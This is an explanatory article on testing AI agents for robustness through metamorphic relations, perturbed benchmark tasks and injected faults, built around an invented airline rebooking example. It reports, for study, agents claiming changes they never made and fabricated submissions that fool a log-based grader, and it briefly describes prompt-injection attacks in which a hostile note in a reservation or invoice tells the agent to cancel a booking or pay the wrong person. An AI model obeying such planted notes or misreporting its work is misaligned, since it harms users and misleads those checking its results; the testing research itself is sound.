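# Testing the robustness of AI agents with metamorphic relations, perturbations and injected faults

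## What an agent test contains and what gets changed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading their results. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. To test robustness, testers deliberately change the conditions of these tasks, for example by rewording a request, renaming a database field or making a tool time out, and measure how often the agent still succeeds. Much of the method comes from software engineering. Programmers have long used metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs across related inputs, when they cannot state the correct output. Operators of large online services use chaos engineering, in which they break parts of their own systems to find out whether the rest keeps working.

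### The parts of a test

An agent task has four parts in the notation of Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025): a description *d* of what the user wants, an initial state *S*₀, a set of tools *T* and a verifier *v*. The state is whatever the tools can read and change, such as database records, files or web pages. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first prompt to the last action. The verifier compares the initial state with the state *S*f that the agent leaves behind, and *v*(*S*₀, *S*f) is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The verifier is also called a checker or, in software testing, an oracle.

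This invented example, which later sections reuse, shows the parts of a test. Ana Sousa holds reservation K7Q2 for an economy seat from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 June. She asks the agent, "Please move my flight to 5 June." The initial state is the airline's database, which contains her reservation, other passengers' reservations and a list of flights, including one to Oslo on 5 June with free seats. The agent has five tools: `get_reservation`, `search_flights`, `change_reservation`, `cancel_reservation` and `book_reservation`. It also has the airline's rules, which allow one free date change. After the run, the checker looks up K7Q2. The run passes if the record still has her name, route and cabin, the date is 5 June, the status is "confirmed", and nobody else's reservation has changed.

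This checker ignores the conversation, so an agent that writes "Your flight is now on 5 June" without calling `change_reservation` fails. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, likewise defines the outcome of a booking task as whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent told the customer. τ-bench, a benchmark released by the AI company Sierra in 2024, also checks the database. A language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent talks to that customer while calling tools. The benchmark then compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced.

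Grading an agent on its own account of its work can give high scores to wrong results. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own ComtradeBench, where an agent collects pages of trade records from a mock service and submits a cleaned set. The original checker graded the form of the submission and the agent's log. A set of fabricated records with consistent metadata scored 0.987, the same as the correct records, and an empty data file scored 0.648.

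Comparing states avoids that problem but depends on somebody having written down the right final state. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used only the other 26 to test 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Their results page for the full set, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists defects including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that handles the request properly fails both the clean and the changed version, so the task can't show a drop in performance. Even a correct key can be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, though the airline might not have welcomed that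 solution.

The scaffold, which many authors call the harness, is the software between the model and the tools. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop, so a benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected reported results for GPT-4o, an older model, on software repair tasks, and the success rates ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. On τ-bench, Zhang and colleagues changed one model's score by up to 0.267 by switching among the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds. They used 15 retail tasks with one run each, so the difference is four tasks, and chance alone could produce a shift of similar size.

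In robustness tests, the scaffold may also handle the change before it reaches the model. The original ComtradeBench scaffold retried failed calls, removed duplicate records and submitted the result. Two frontier models tied at 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Suppose the airline's scaffold likewise repeats any call that times out. If a tester makes `change_reservation` time out once, the agent will get a perfect result because of the retry code, whatever the model would have done. That may be exactly what the airline wants to know, since it deploys the whole system, but the result can't be used to rank models.

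### Where a test can change

Every part of the airline test can be changed. In each row below, the correct final record is still K7Q2, confirmed, on 5 June.

| Place | A change in the airline example |
|---|---|
| Request | The passenger writes "Could you put me on the 5 June flight instead?" |
| Stored data | The database holds dates as "05 Jun 2026" where it used to hold "2026-06-05" |
| Tool definitions | `change_reservation` becomes `modify_booking`, with a reworded description |
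| Tool replies | `search_flights` returns the same flights in a different order |
| Interface | The agent works through the airline's website, and the "Change flight" button moves into a menu |
| Underlying services | The reservation system times out on the first call and works on the second |

Published tests group these changes differently. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) has four families of change, covering the tool interface, how the user expresses intent, the content tools return and the runtime environment. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts changes by the element of the agent's decision problem they affect, so a rewritten tool description and a first call that times out fall under separate headings. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes the request, the procedures that govern the task, the context carried over from earlier interaction, and the "tool contract", which covers tool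 names, argument formats and the fields tools return. The table has no separate rows for the procedures and the carried-over context. In the airline example, they would be the rule on free date changes and, say, a summary of an earlier call in which Ana Sousa asked about flights on 7 June.

Xu and colleagues classify renaming a tool's parameter as a tool-contract change, while Rabanser and colleagues classify it as an environment change. Two papers can therefore report on "tool" and "environment" robustness after making the same edit, so the labels deserve some care when results from different groups are compared.

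Xu and colleagues also vary whether the information at each place is missing, mixed with irrelevant additions, or wrong. Four places and three kinds of damage give 12 families. Missing information complicates the test. If the passenger writes only "Please move my flight", the agent can finish the task only by asking for the date. The test therefore needs a simulated passenger who supplies the date when asked, and a rule that the agent must ask. The expected record does not change, but an agent that guesses 4 June instead of asking rightly fails.

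### Perturbations, faults and attacks

When a perturbation preserves meaning, the tools still work as defined and the request still means the same thing, so a correct agent should leave the same final record as it would without the perturbation. This expected match between the two runs is a metamorphic relation. The first five rows of the table list meaning-preserving perturbations.

The last row is an operational fault, in which some part of the system malfunctions during the run. For example, a service times out, a list of flights arrives cut off halfway, or `change_reservation` returns "success" when the database has not changed. The agent then has to do something extra, such as trying again or reading the record back to verify the change. Gupta classifies faults by whether a retry can succeed. A dropped connection usually clears on the next call, but a refusal caused by a suspended account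 does not. A test with permanent faults needs a second definition of success. If the airline's reservation system stays down for the whole run, the best the agent can do is leave K7Q2 on 3 June and tell the passenger so, but a checker that accepts only 5 June will count that as a failure.

An attack comes from an adversary who wants a particular result. Somebody with access to the remarks field of K7Q2 might write there that the agent must cancel the booking. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, study this kind of edit with a hostile note in an invoice that tells the agent to pay the wrong person. An attack differs from the other two kinds of change because the adversary selects it to make the agent fail. Ordinary variation is not selected this way, so its natural measure is a failure rate over the changes that users and systems produce. An attacker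 can try ten notes and keep the one that works, so Shahriyar and colleagues count a task as successfully attacked if at least one permitted note succeeds.

This section covers perturbations and faults, not deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same boundary by restricting reliability to natural variation and incidental faults. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, also treats adversarial "red-team" probing as a separate activity with its own methods. The boundary is not always clear, because a false "success" message could come from a buggy server or a malicious one, and the agent receives identical text in both cases. Both kinds of work also use the same method to check whether a changed test is still fair, so a study of hostile notes can also inform tests that reword requests.

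### What a clean success rate leaves out

A benchmark's ordinary score, the clean success rate, is an average over the conditions that its designers happened to pick. These usually include one wording per task, one database layout and tools that always answer. Agents can get the same score in different ways. Suppose that in the clean airline test the right flight always comes first in the reply to `search_flights`. An agent that reads the dates and picks the flight on 5 June passes, and so does an agent that always takes the first entry. If the list is reordered so that another flight comes first, the second agent fails. Additional clean runs would not reveal this difference, because the right flight would still come first.

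Models with the same score on clean tasks can lose very different amounts when the tasks are changed. Xu and colleagues ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, changing every task once for each of their 12 families of perturbations. On APEX-Agents, which consists of office work in banking, consulting and law, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean tasks. On the changed tasks, Hunyuan-3-High scored 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 36.4, so their robustness drops (clean score minus perturbed score) were 9.9 and 27.6 points. This difference may not be a fixed trait of the two models. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of workflows across software applications, the order reversed, with Hunyuan-3-High losing 7.7 points and Qwen3.8-Max losing 4.9. The task sets are also small, and several of the researchers work at Tencent Hunyuan, which makes Hunyuan-3-High. Even so, nobody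 could have predicted either gap from the clean scores.

Changed conditions do not always lower accuracy much. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into a fifth of tool calls and altered data formats and naming conventions, and most models stayed close to their clean accuracy under both. The models differed far more in how well they handled paraphrased instructions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected real technical failures to be harder to handle than rewording. The result is another reason to measure each kind of change separately.

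### From a lower score to a finding

Suppose the airline agent passes the clean test but fails after a change. To conclude that the change broke the agent, the tester needs evidence on two points, and comparing scores alone provides neither.

The changed test must still pose the same task. Suppose a tester varies the date format by writing the request as "Please move my flight to 05/06/2026". A European reads 5 June but an American reads 6 May, so an agent that searches for flights on 6 May has interpreted the request reasonably. Edits to the database can also break the task. If the tester adds a hundred reservations to clutter it and happens to fill the flight on 5 June, the task no longer has a solution. Shahriyar and colleagues set four conditions for a valid variant, which they call a "candidate": it is well formed, the rules of the test permit the edit, the facts that define the task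 are unchanged, and some acceptable way to finish still exists. A hostile remark on K7Q2 meets these conditions because the right date is still 5 June, but changing the date in the request to 7 June does not, even though the edit looks small.

Disabling `change_reservation` is harder to classify. The agent could still cancel K7Q2 and book a new seat on 5 June, if the airline's rules allow date changes to be made that way. But the new reservation would have a new reference, and a checker that looks up K7Q2 would find a cancelled booking. The test designers have to decide beforehand whether this route counts, because deciding afterwards would leave room to throw out whichever variants gave inconvenient results. Shahriyar and colleagues run their checks before any agent sees the variant, and they keep the definition of success outside it so that an edit cannot change the standard for judging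 the agent.

The change must also be the cause of the failure. Xu and colleagues rule out some other causes by running every model in the same scaffold and grading both halves of each clean and changed pair with the same checker. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists more things to hold constant in any such comparison, including task order, stopping rules and the model's API settings. Chance can still cause a difference, because agents do not behave identically from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling wherever the models allowed it and still saw the same agent solve a task on one run and fail it on another. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that any difference within a pair is attributable to the change is therefore too strong.

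Chance alone can make a harmless change look harmful. If an agent completes every task with probability 0.8 and a change has no effect on it, the probability that it passes the clean run and fails the changed one is still 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Over 25 tasks, a tester should expect four such pairs, each of which looks like a failure caused by the change. About four others should go the opposite way, failing clean and passing changed, but a tester looking for breakages has little reason to examine those. Running the unchanged test twice on each task would also be expected to produce four pairs in which the agent passes the first run and fails the second.

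## Metamorphic relations over the state an agent leaves behind

The airline test works because somebody decided in advance that K7Q2 should end up on 5 June. If the airline wanted to test its agent on 50,000 old requests, it would have to pay people to work out the correct final record for each one, and some of their answers would be wrong, as some of τ-bench's were. Software testers call this the oracle problem. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues say it occurs when there is no way to verify a program's results, or when verifying them costs too much.

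### The classical method

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running a program on several related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a tester who runs a sine program on *x* = 1 may have no independent value to compare the answer with. But sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so the tester can also run the program on π − 1, about 2.1416, and compare the two answers. If the program returns 0.8415 for the first and 0.8390 for the second, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct value of sin(1).

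Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, divide the procedure into four steps. The tester chooses a source input (here 1), transforms it into a follow-up input (π − 1), runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

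R_i(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ R_o(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), with *n* ≥ 2

Here *f* is the program under test, R_i is a relation between the inputs and R_o is a relation between the outputs. For the sine program, R_i is *x*₂ = π − *x*₁, and R_o is *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂), within rounding error. If the inputs satisfy R_i and the outputs break R_o, the program has a fault.

A program can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes metamorphic relations as "necessary, but not sufficient" for correctness.

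A follow-up test can also depend on the output of the first run. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly returns position 6. They then search for its neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be in positions 5 and 7. The program misses both, because it skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half of a list. They argue that a test the program has passed is still useful because the tester can build harder tests from it.

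They also warned that follow-up tests should not modify a live database. Almost every airline task does modify one, so the tester has to work on a copy and restore the initial state before each run. Otherwise the second run starts with K7Q2 already on 5 June, so an agent that does nothing would pass.

### The action metamorphic relation

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta adapts the method to agents by defining an action metamorphic relation, a pair (φ, ψ). The function φ turns one task description into another, and ψ specifies how the two final states must be related. The tester runs the agent on a task description *d* and records the final state *S*f, then restores *S*₀, runs the agent on φ(*d*) and records *S*′f. The relation holds if *S*′f is the state that ψ specifies for *S*f.

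All nine relations that Gupta lists expect the same result after a change to the wording. The tester may swap in synonyms, paraphrase the request, switch between active and passive voice, reorder the constraints, split or merge instructions, add irrelevant information, include a correction, write a date in another format, or replace a date with a relative expression such as "tomorrow". If a test also edits the database or the tools, φ must act on *S*₀ and the tool set as well as the description.

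When ψ is the identity, as it is for most relations, Gupta requires only that *v*(*S*₀, *S*f) = *v*(*S*₀, *S*′f), meaning that the checker gives both runs the same verdict. This is weaker than requiring the two final states to be the same, as an identity ψ would suggest. An agent that leaves K7Q2 on 3 June in one run and cancels it in the other satisfies the condition because both runs fail, though the difference would matter a great deal to the passenger. The condition also needs an answer key for the source task, so it saves the tester from writing a second key for the variant but does not solve the oracle problem. Comparing the two states directly does help with that problem, because the tester can see that they disagree without knowing which one is right.

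Comparing the agent's replies would miss some failures and report others that did not happen. A reply can claim a change that the agent never made, and replies as different as "Your flight is now on 5 June" and "All done, see you on the Friday departure" can describe the same record. Comparing action sequences would also report false failures, because there is more than one acceptable way to do the job. One run may look up the reservation, search for flights and make the change, while another may search twice before looking anything up.

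Comparing final states does not catch every failure. If Ana Sousa asks how much luggage she can bring, a correct agent changes nothing in the database, so the tester still has to compare the answers. An agent that opened ten other passengers' reservations while changing K7Q2 would also leave the right final state, so privacy rules need a separate check on the log of tool calls.

### Differences that do not count

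Two correct runs almost never leave databases that match byte for byte. The comparison has to ignore differences that any two runs would produce, such as these:

| Field | First run | Second run | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of K7Q2 | 2026-06-05 | 2026-06-05 | Compare |
| "Last modified" time of K7Q2 | 1 June, 09:14 | 1 June, 11:37 | Ignore |
| Number of the entry in the change log | 88121 | 88134 | Ignore |
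| Reference of a newly booked seat | P4M8 | T9X1 | Replace with a neutral label, then compare |
| Agent's note on the reservation | "Moved at customer's request" | "Date change, free" | Ignore, unless the task asks for a particular note |

New booking references need the most care because other tables point to them. If the payments table records a fare against P4M8 in one run and T9X1 in the other, the tester has to replace both references with the same label, say "new-1", in every table. Deleting them would lose the link between the payment and the booking. Fixing the test system's clock and making it assign record numbers in the same order every time prevents some other differences. Where a table has no meaningful order, sorting its rows before the comparison removes another harmless difference.

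A comparison can easily ignore too much. If it disregards all reservation references, an agent that cancels K7Q2 and books a new seat looks the same as one that changes the date, even if the test designers decided not to accept cancelling and rebooking. Timestamps can matter too, for instance if the airline forbids changes in the last 24 hours before departure. Running the clean task a few times shows which fields vary, but somebody still has to judge whether each variation is harmless. A seat number that changes from run to run might be noise, or the agent might be ignoring the passenger's request for an aisle seat.

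### Relations that expect no change and relations that expect a particular change

An invariance relation expects the same final state, apart from the harmless differences. For the request "Please move my flight to 5 June", each of these changes should leave K7Q2 confirmed on 5 June:

- The passenger writes "Could my flight be moved to 5 June?"
- She adds that she is going to her sister's wedding.
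- She writes "Please move my flight to 6 June. Sorry, I meant 5 June."
- The system date is Monday 1 June, and she asks for "this Friday".
- The database contains another hundred reservations, all on flights to Madrid.
- The database stores dates as "05 Jun 2026". Here ψ has to translate the format before the comparison.

The fourth relation holds only if the agent can find out what day it is. If neither the prompt nor any tool gives the date, the tester has removed information from the task.

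An expected-change relation predicts how the second state should differ from the first. The idea is nearly as old as the method. *Using JML Runtime Assertion Checking to Automate Metamorphic Testing (2008)* describes follow-up inputs whose correct output the tester can easily compute from the original output, whether or not the two are equal. In the airline example, the tester could use these:

| Source request | Change | Expected relation between the final states |
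|---|---|---|
| "Please move my flight to 5 June" | She asks for 6 June, when there are also free seats | The same, except that K7Q2 is one day later |
| "Please move my flight to 5 June" | Every flight on 5 June is full | K7Q2 is on 5 June after the first run and still on 3 June after the second |
| "Book me a seat to Oslo on 5 June" | She asks for two seats, one for her brother | One more passenger on the new reservation and a higher total fare |
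| "Book me a seat to Oslo on 5 June" | Every fare in the database doubles | The same booking at twice the fare |
| "Book me the cheapest seat to Oslo on 5 June" | A new flight undercuts all the others | The new booking is on the added flight, at a lower fare |

The row with two seats is marked "higher" because the fare may not exactly double. The airline might have one seat left at the lowest price and charge more for the next. An inequality like this raises fewer false alarms than an equation but misses more errors. For example, an agent that mistakenly puts both passengers in business class also raises the fare, so it would pass this check.

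Expected-change relations catch agents that ignore part of the input. An agent that moves every passenger to 5 June, whatever date they ask for, passes all six invariance tests above but fails when Ana Sousa asks for 6 June. The prediction should be as specific as the tester can make it. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks. Many of those that do not expect equivalence require only that the output differ, for example after the tester adds a negation. That requirement would be far too weak for the airline, because an agent that cancels the booking when asked for 6 June also produces a different state.

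A metamorphic relation can be wrong for a particular input. Cho and colleagues applied 36 of their relations to three language models in about 561,000 test executions and found violations in 18% of cases on average. They checked 937 violations by hand and judged only around 60% to be real faults. They attribute most of the false alarms to the difficulty of applying metamorphic testing to natural language, where a synonym or paraphrase may shift the meaning. Their tests covered single text answers. Agent tests that compare database records avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting outputs, but rewording an input can still change its meaning.

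### An experiment on invariance

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested how steady seven language models are when the same problem appears in different forms. They used 19 multi-step problems in subjects such as physics, chemistry and economics. Seven of their transformations should preserve the answer: leaving the problem unchanged, paraphrasing it, reordering its facts, expanding it, shortening it, and framing it as an academic or a business question. The eighth, which they call contrastive, adds a comparison with an alternative scenario or a common misconception, and serves as a control.

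The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to a reference solution. A separate small model converted both texts to vectors, and the score was the cosine of the angle between them, so a score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers called an answer stable if its score changed by less than 0.05 after the transformation.

| Model | Mean score | Mean size of the score change | Stable answers |
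|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |

de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that within a family of models the larger one tends to be less robust. Their numbers support this for Qwen3 only. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model has the smaller score changes and more than twice the share of stable answers. The two Hermes models split, since the larger one has bigger changes on average but more stable answers, and the researchers' own test found no significant difference between them.

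The effect of each transformation is more informative. The academic and business framings barely changed most models' scores. Reordering the facts lowered the mean score of DeepSeek-R1 by 0.171 and that of gpt-oss-20b by 0.270. The contrastive version lowered every model's mean score, by between 0.088 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) and 0.449 (gpt-oss-120b), which de Zarzà and colleagues interpret as a universal weakness. But they also say that the contrastive version does not strictly preserve meaning, so a changed answer is not necessarily a violation. The percentages in the last column match counts out of 152 (19 problems times all eight transformations), so the stability rate seems to include the control.

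Despite the title, the models in this experiment had no tools and changed no state. They answered in text, once per problem and transformation, with random sampling. Text similarity is also a weak measure of correctness, because solutions ending in "12 metres per second" and "21 metres per second" can get nearly the same score. Answers that are equally far from the reference every time count as stable, and the most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored well below the two Hermes models.

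### Relations over observations and environments

A relation can also apply to what an agent reports about its surroundings while it works. In *MetaSpace*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. They showed six multimodal models images from recorded runs of simulated household robots, robot arms and drones, and asked about directions, distances and sizes. If a model places the lamp east of the chair, it must also place the chair west of the lamp. MetaSpace has six such relations, three from logic and three from geometry. One of the geometric relations is the triangle inequality, which limits how far apart two objects can be, given the model's estimates of their distances from a third.

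The images don't need to be labelled with correct answers, so the researchers could generate 30,300 tests automatically and give them all to every model. The models broke the relations in between 43% and 54% of tests. Five human volunteers answered a tenth of the tests and scored 0.96, where 1 means no violations. Two of the geometric relations need a tolerance because nobody estimates depth exactly. Xu, Xiao and colleagues set it from the precision of the volunteers' estimates. Loosening the tolerance for depth by half raised GPT-4o's score on that relation only from 0.44 to 0.48, so most of the failures were not near misses.

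This kind of relation can find errors that a successful final state hides. In an example from Xu, Xiao and colleagues, a 1.7-metre-tall agent judges a 2-metre door to be 1.8 metres high and still gets through. To compare methods, they pooled the errors that their own tests (MetaSpace) and five existing benchmarks found in the same runs, and had independent reviewers keep the 1,080 that mattered for the task. MetaSpace had found 988 of these, and a benchmark that checks only whether the task succeeded had found 35. The 92 errors that MetaSpace missed were consistent but false, such as a claim that A is left of B and B is right of A when A is on the right. MetaSpace probably missed more than these, because the pool contained only errors that at least one method had found.

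The airline tester could similarly check how the agent reads a flight list. If the agent says that the morning flight is cheaper than the noon flight and the noon flight is cheaper than the evening flight, it must also say that the morning flight is cheaper than the evening flight.

Gross and colleagues test reinforcement-learning policies, programs that learn by trial and error which action to take in a simulated environment. Their tool, Gimitest, wraps the simulator so that a tester can alter the environment before any step, for instance by changing gravity or adding wind. They used it on Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Under their metamorphic relation, a bug is a case where the policy succeeds from one starting position but fails from an easier one with the pole closer to vertical, and they found over 100 of these.

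This relation applies only from the harder case to the easier one, and the agent need not behave the same way in both. For the airline, a tester could shorten the list that `search_flights` returns from forty flights to four, keeping the one on 5 June. An agent that found the right flight among forty should find it among four. The tester has to judge correctly which case is easier, and that is less obvious for a language model than for a pole at different angles. A shorter list could, for example, remove the entries that showed the agent how to read the date column.

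### Success probabilities instead of single pairs

Like the program that returned 0 for every sine, an agent that apologises and does nothing satisfies every invariance relation, because it leaves K7Q2 on 3 June after every rewording. One remedy is to count only the tasks on which the source run succeeded. Another is to add expected-change relations, which the idle agent fails whenever the predicted difference requires it to act. Even with these remedies, the clean success rate needs to be reported next to the result, because an agent can be perfectly consistent without completing its tasks.

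Random variation causes the opposite error. In classical testing, one broken relation proves a fault because the program is deterministic. Agents vary between runs, so if an agent succeeds with probability *p* and rewording the task has no effect on it, the verdicts of the original and reworded runs will still differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 9.5% for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, 50% for one that succeeds half the time, and 0% for one that always fails. Ranking agents by how rarely they break the relation would therefore put the agent that always fails first.

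The relation therefore has to link probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the agent succeeds on the source task and *p*′ the probability that it succeeds on the follow-up task, where success means reaching the state that the relation predicts. An invariance relation requires *p*′ = *p*, or in practice that the two differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. The harder-to-easier relation from Cart Pole becomes *p*′ ≥ *p*. Some expected-change relations also give an equality. For example, moving a flight to 6 June should be as easy as moving it to 5 June. But telling a passenger that the flight is full is a different skill from changing a date, so in that case the tester can only set a minimum for *p*′.

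Estimating these probabilities takes repeated runs of both tasks, plus a statistical test of whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Without an answer key, the tester can instead estimate how often two runs leave matching states. If two runs of the unchanged task match 70% of the time, a source run and a follow-up run with a harmless rewording should also match about 70% of the time. A clearly lower rate means the rewording changed what the agent does, though it does not show which version the agent handles better.

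An agent's success rate can stay the same while its failures get worse. Suppose the agent moves booking K7Q2 correctly in 80% of runs with either wording. In the other 20%, it leaves the booking on 3 June when given the original wording, so Ana Sousa can ask again, but cancels the booking when given the new wording. To catch this, the tester has to compare how often each final state occurs under the two wordings, including the wrong states.

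## Perturbed versions of tool-use and office-work benchmarks

Metamorphic relations let a tester work without an answer key. A tester can also change the tasks in an existing benchmark in ways that don't change the correct answers, then reuse its answer key. This saves a lot of work, because realistic tasks with reliable checkers are slow to write.

### From a clean task to a pair

If the airline task belonged to a published benchmark, a tester could build variants of it as follows.

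1. Choose a benchmark with a checker that runs automatically and judges the result. The airline checker qualifies because it looks up K7Q2.
2. List everything the agent reads in each task, such as the request, the airline's rules and the tool definitions. Tasks differ here, and a task without written rules has no rules to edit.
3. Write the edits. A few lines of code can put every date in another format. A language model can follow a prompt such as "Restate this request as a customer in a hurry would."
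4. Decide whether the checker still applies. It does if the passenger only rewords her request, but it needs adapting if she leaves out the date.
5. Save the variant beside the original and run the agent on both with the same scaffold and settings. Tasks vary a lot in difficulty, so comparing clean and perturbed versions of different tasks would mix that difficulty with the effect of the edit.

### How AgentPerturb makes its variants

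Xu and colleagues follow this procedure in AgentPerturb, and language models do both the editing and the checking. They start from APEX-Agents, the office-work benchmark, and Toolathlon, the benchmark of workflows across software applications. Their 12 families cross the four places an edit can go with three types of damage. Applied to the airline task, the families might look like this:

| Place | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
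|---|---|---|---|
| Request | She leaves out the date | 300 words about the wedding come first | "Move my fligth to 5 June" |
| Procedures | The instructions skip the check for free seats | A guide to hotel bookings precedes the rules | The instructions call the tool `changeReservation` |
| Earlier conversation | The summary omits K7Q2 | The summary includes a settled luggage query | The summary has "k7q2" |
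| Tool contract | `search_flights` no longer lists its date field | Three invented tools resemble the real ones | The description says `search_flights` covers domestic flights only |

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the clean task and picks a place and a type of damage that the task can support. A second prompt, with examples for that combination, produces the replacement text. A script then writes the text into a copy of the task, so the model never touches the grading files.

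The model is prompted to make edits that a careless agent will follow and a careful agent will notice. It must write in the original author's voice and avoid words like "fake" or "benchmark" that would reveal the edit. These variants are therefore probably harder than ordinary sloppy input, and the performance losses they cause should not be read as estimates of losses in a real office.

APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations to perturb, so the model invents one and then perturbs it. The comparison is fair only if the clean run also gets the invented conversation, as it was before perturbation. Otherwise the two runs differ in both the added conversation and the perturbation, and either could cause a failure.

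A test that removes necessary information can also require the agent to ask for it. One APEX-Agents task asks how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. Investors value the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly operating earnings, and the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns $466 million. The gain is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes the agent carried over from the earlier conversation. The correct answer stayed the same, but they added a rule that the agent must ask for the missing figure, which a simulated user then supplies. Instead of asking, the agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported the price of the company, $2,097 million.

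The value 17.1 also appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. An agent could have found the right answer there without asking anyone, so a fair checker has to accept that route too.

A separate language model then verifies each variant and rejects it unless exactly one place has changed, the goal and answer are the same, the answer can still be reached, and the task still runs. These checks are close to the four conditions of Shahriyar and colleagues. Rejected variants are regenerated. Xu and colleagues don't report how many variants the verifier rejected or how often people agreed with it. These figures matter because the verifier should reject one of their own examples. In a coding task, their "incorrect" edit to the user's request changes the target branch from "main" to "release". An agent that then works on the release branch has done what the user asked, so the edit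 changes the goal.

### What AgentPerturb found

Xu and colleagues ran each model once on each clean task and once on each of the task's 12 variants. The percentages are the drop in score divided by the clean score.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
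| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
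| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Scores drop by an average of 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the relative loss is larger on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues compare the benchmarks by relative loss because APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon grades each run only as pass or fail.

The relative losses on Toolathlon are based on very few successes. Each of the 25 tasks had one clean run, so Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16.0 means it solved four tasks. If it had solved three, its loss would have been about 31% instead of 48.1%. The 25 tasks are also the only ones of 79 whose runs all finished within the researchers' computing budget, so they may not be typical of the benchmark.

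The most harmful edits differed between the benchmarks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination of edit type and location. An agent that guesses when it should ask will fail these variants however well it uses tools. On APEX-Agents, several combinations did similar damage, with incorrect procedures doing slightly more than the rest. Overall on that benchmark, procedures were the most harmful location to edit, and redundant text was the most harmful type of edit. These breakdowns cover only the five models with separate scores for every family on both benchmarks.

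The size of an edit did not reliably predict its effect. For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. One rewritten description falsely claimed that a file reader could open only certain file types. A tool with a false description still runs and returns no error, so nothing alerts the agent to the problem. However, each group has only 19 variants, and the difference between them comes to three runs.

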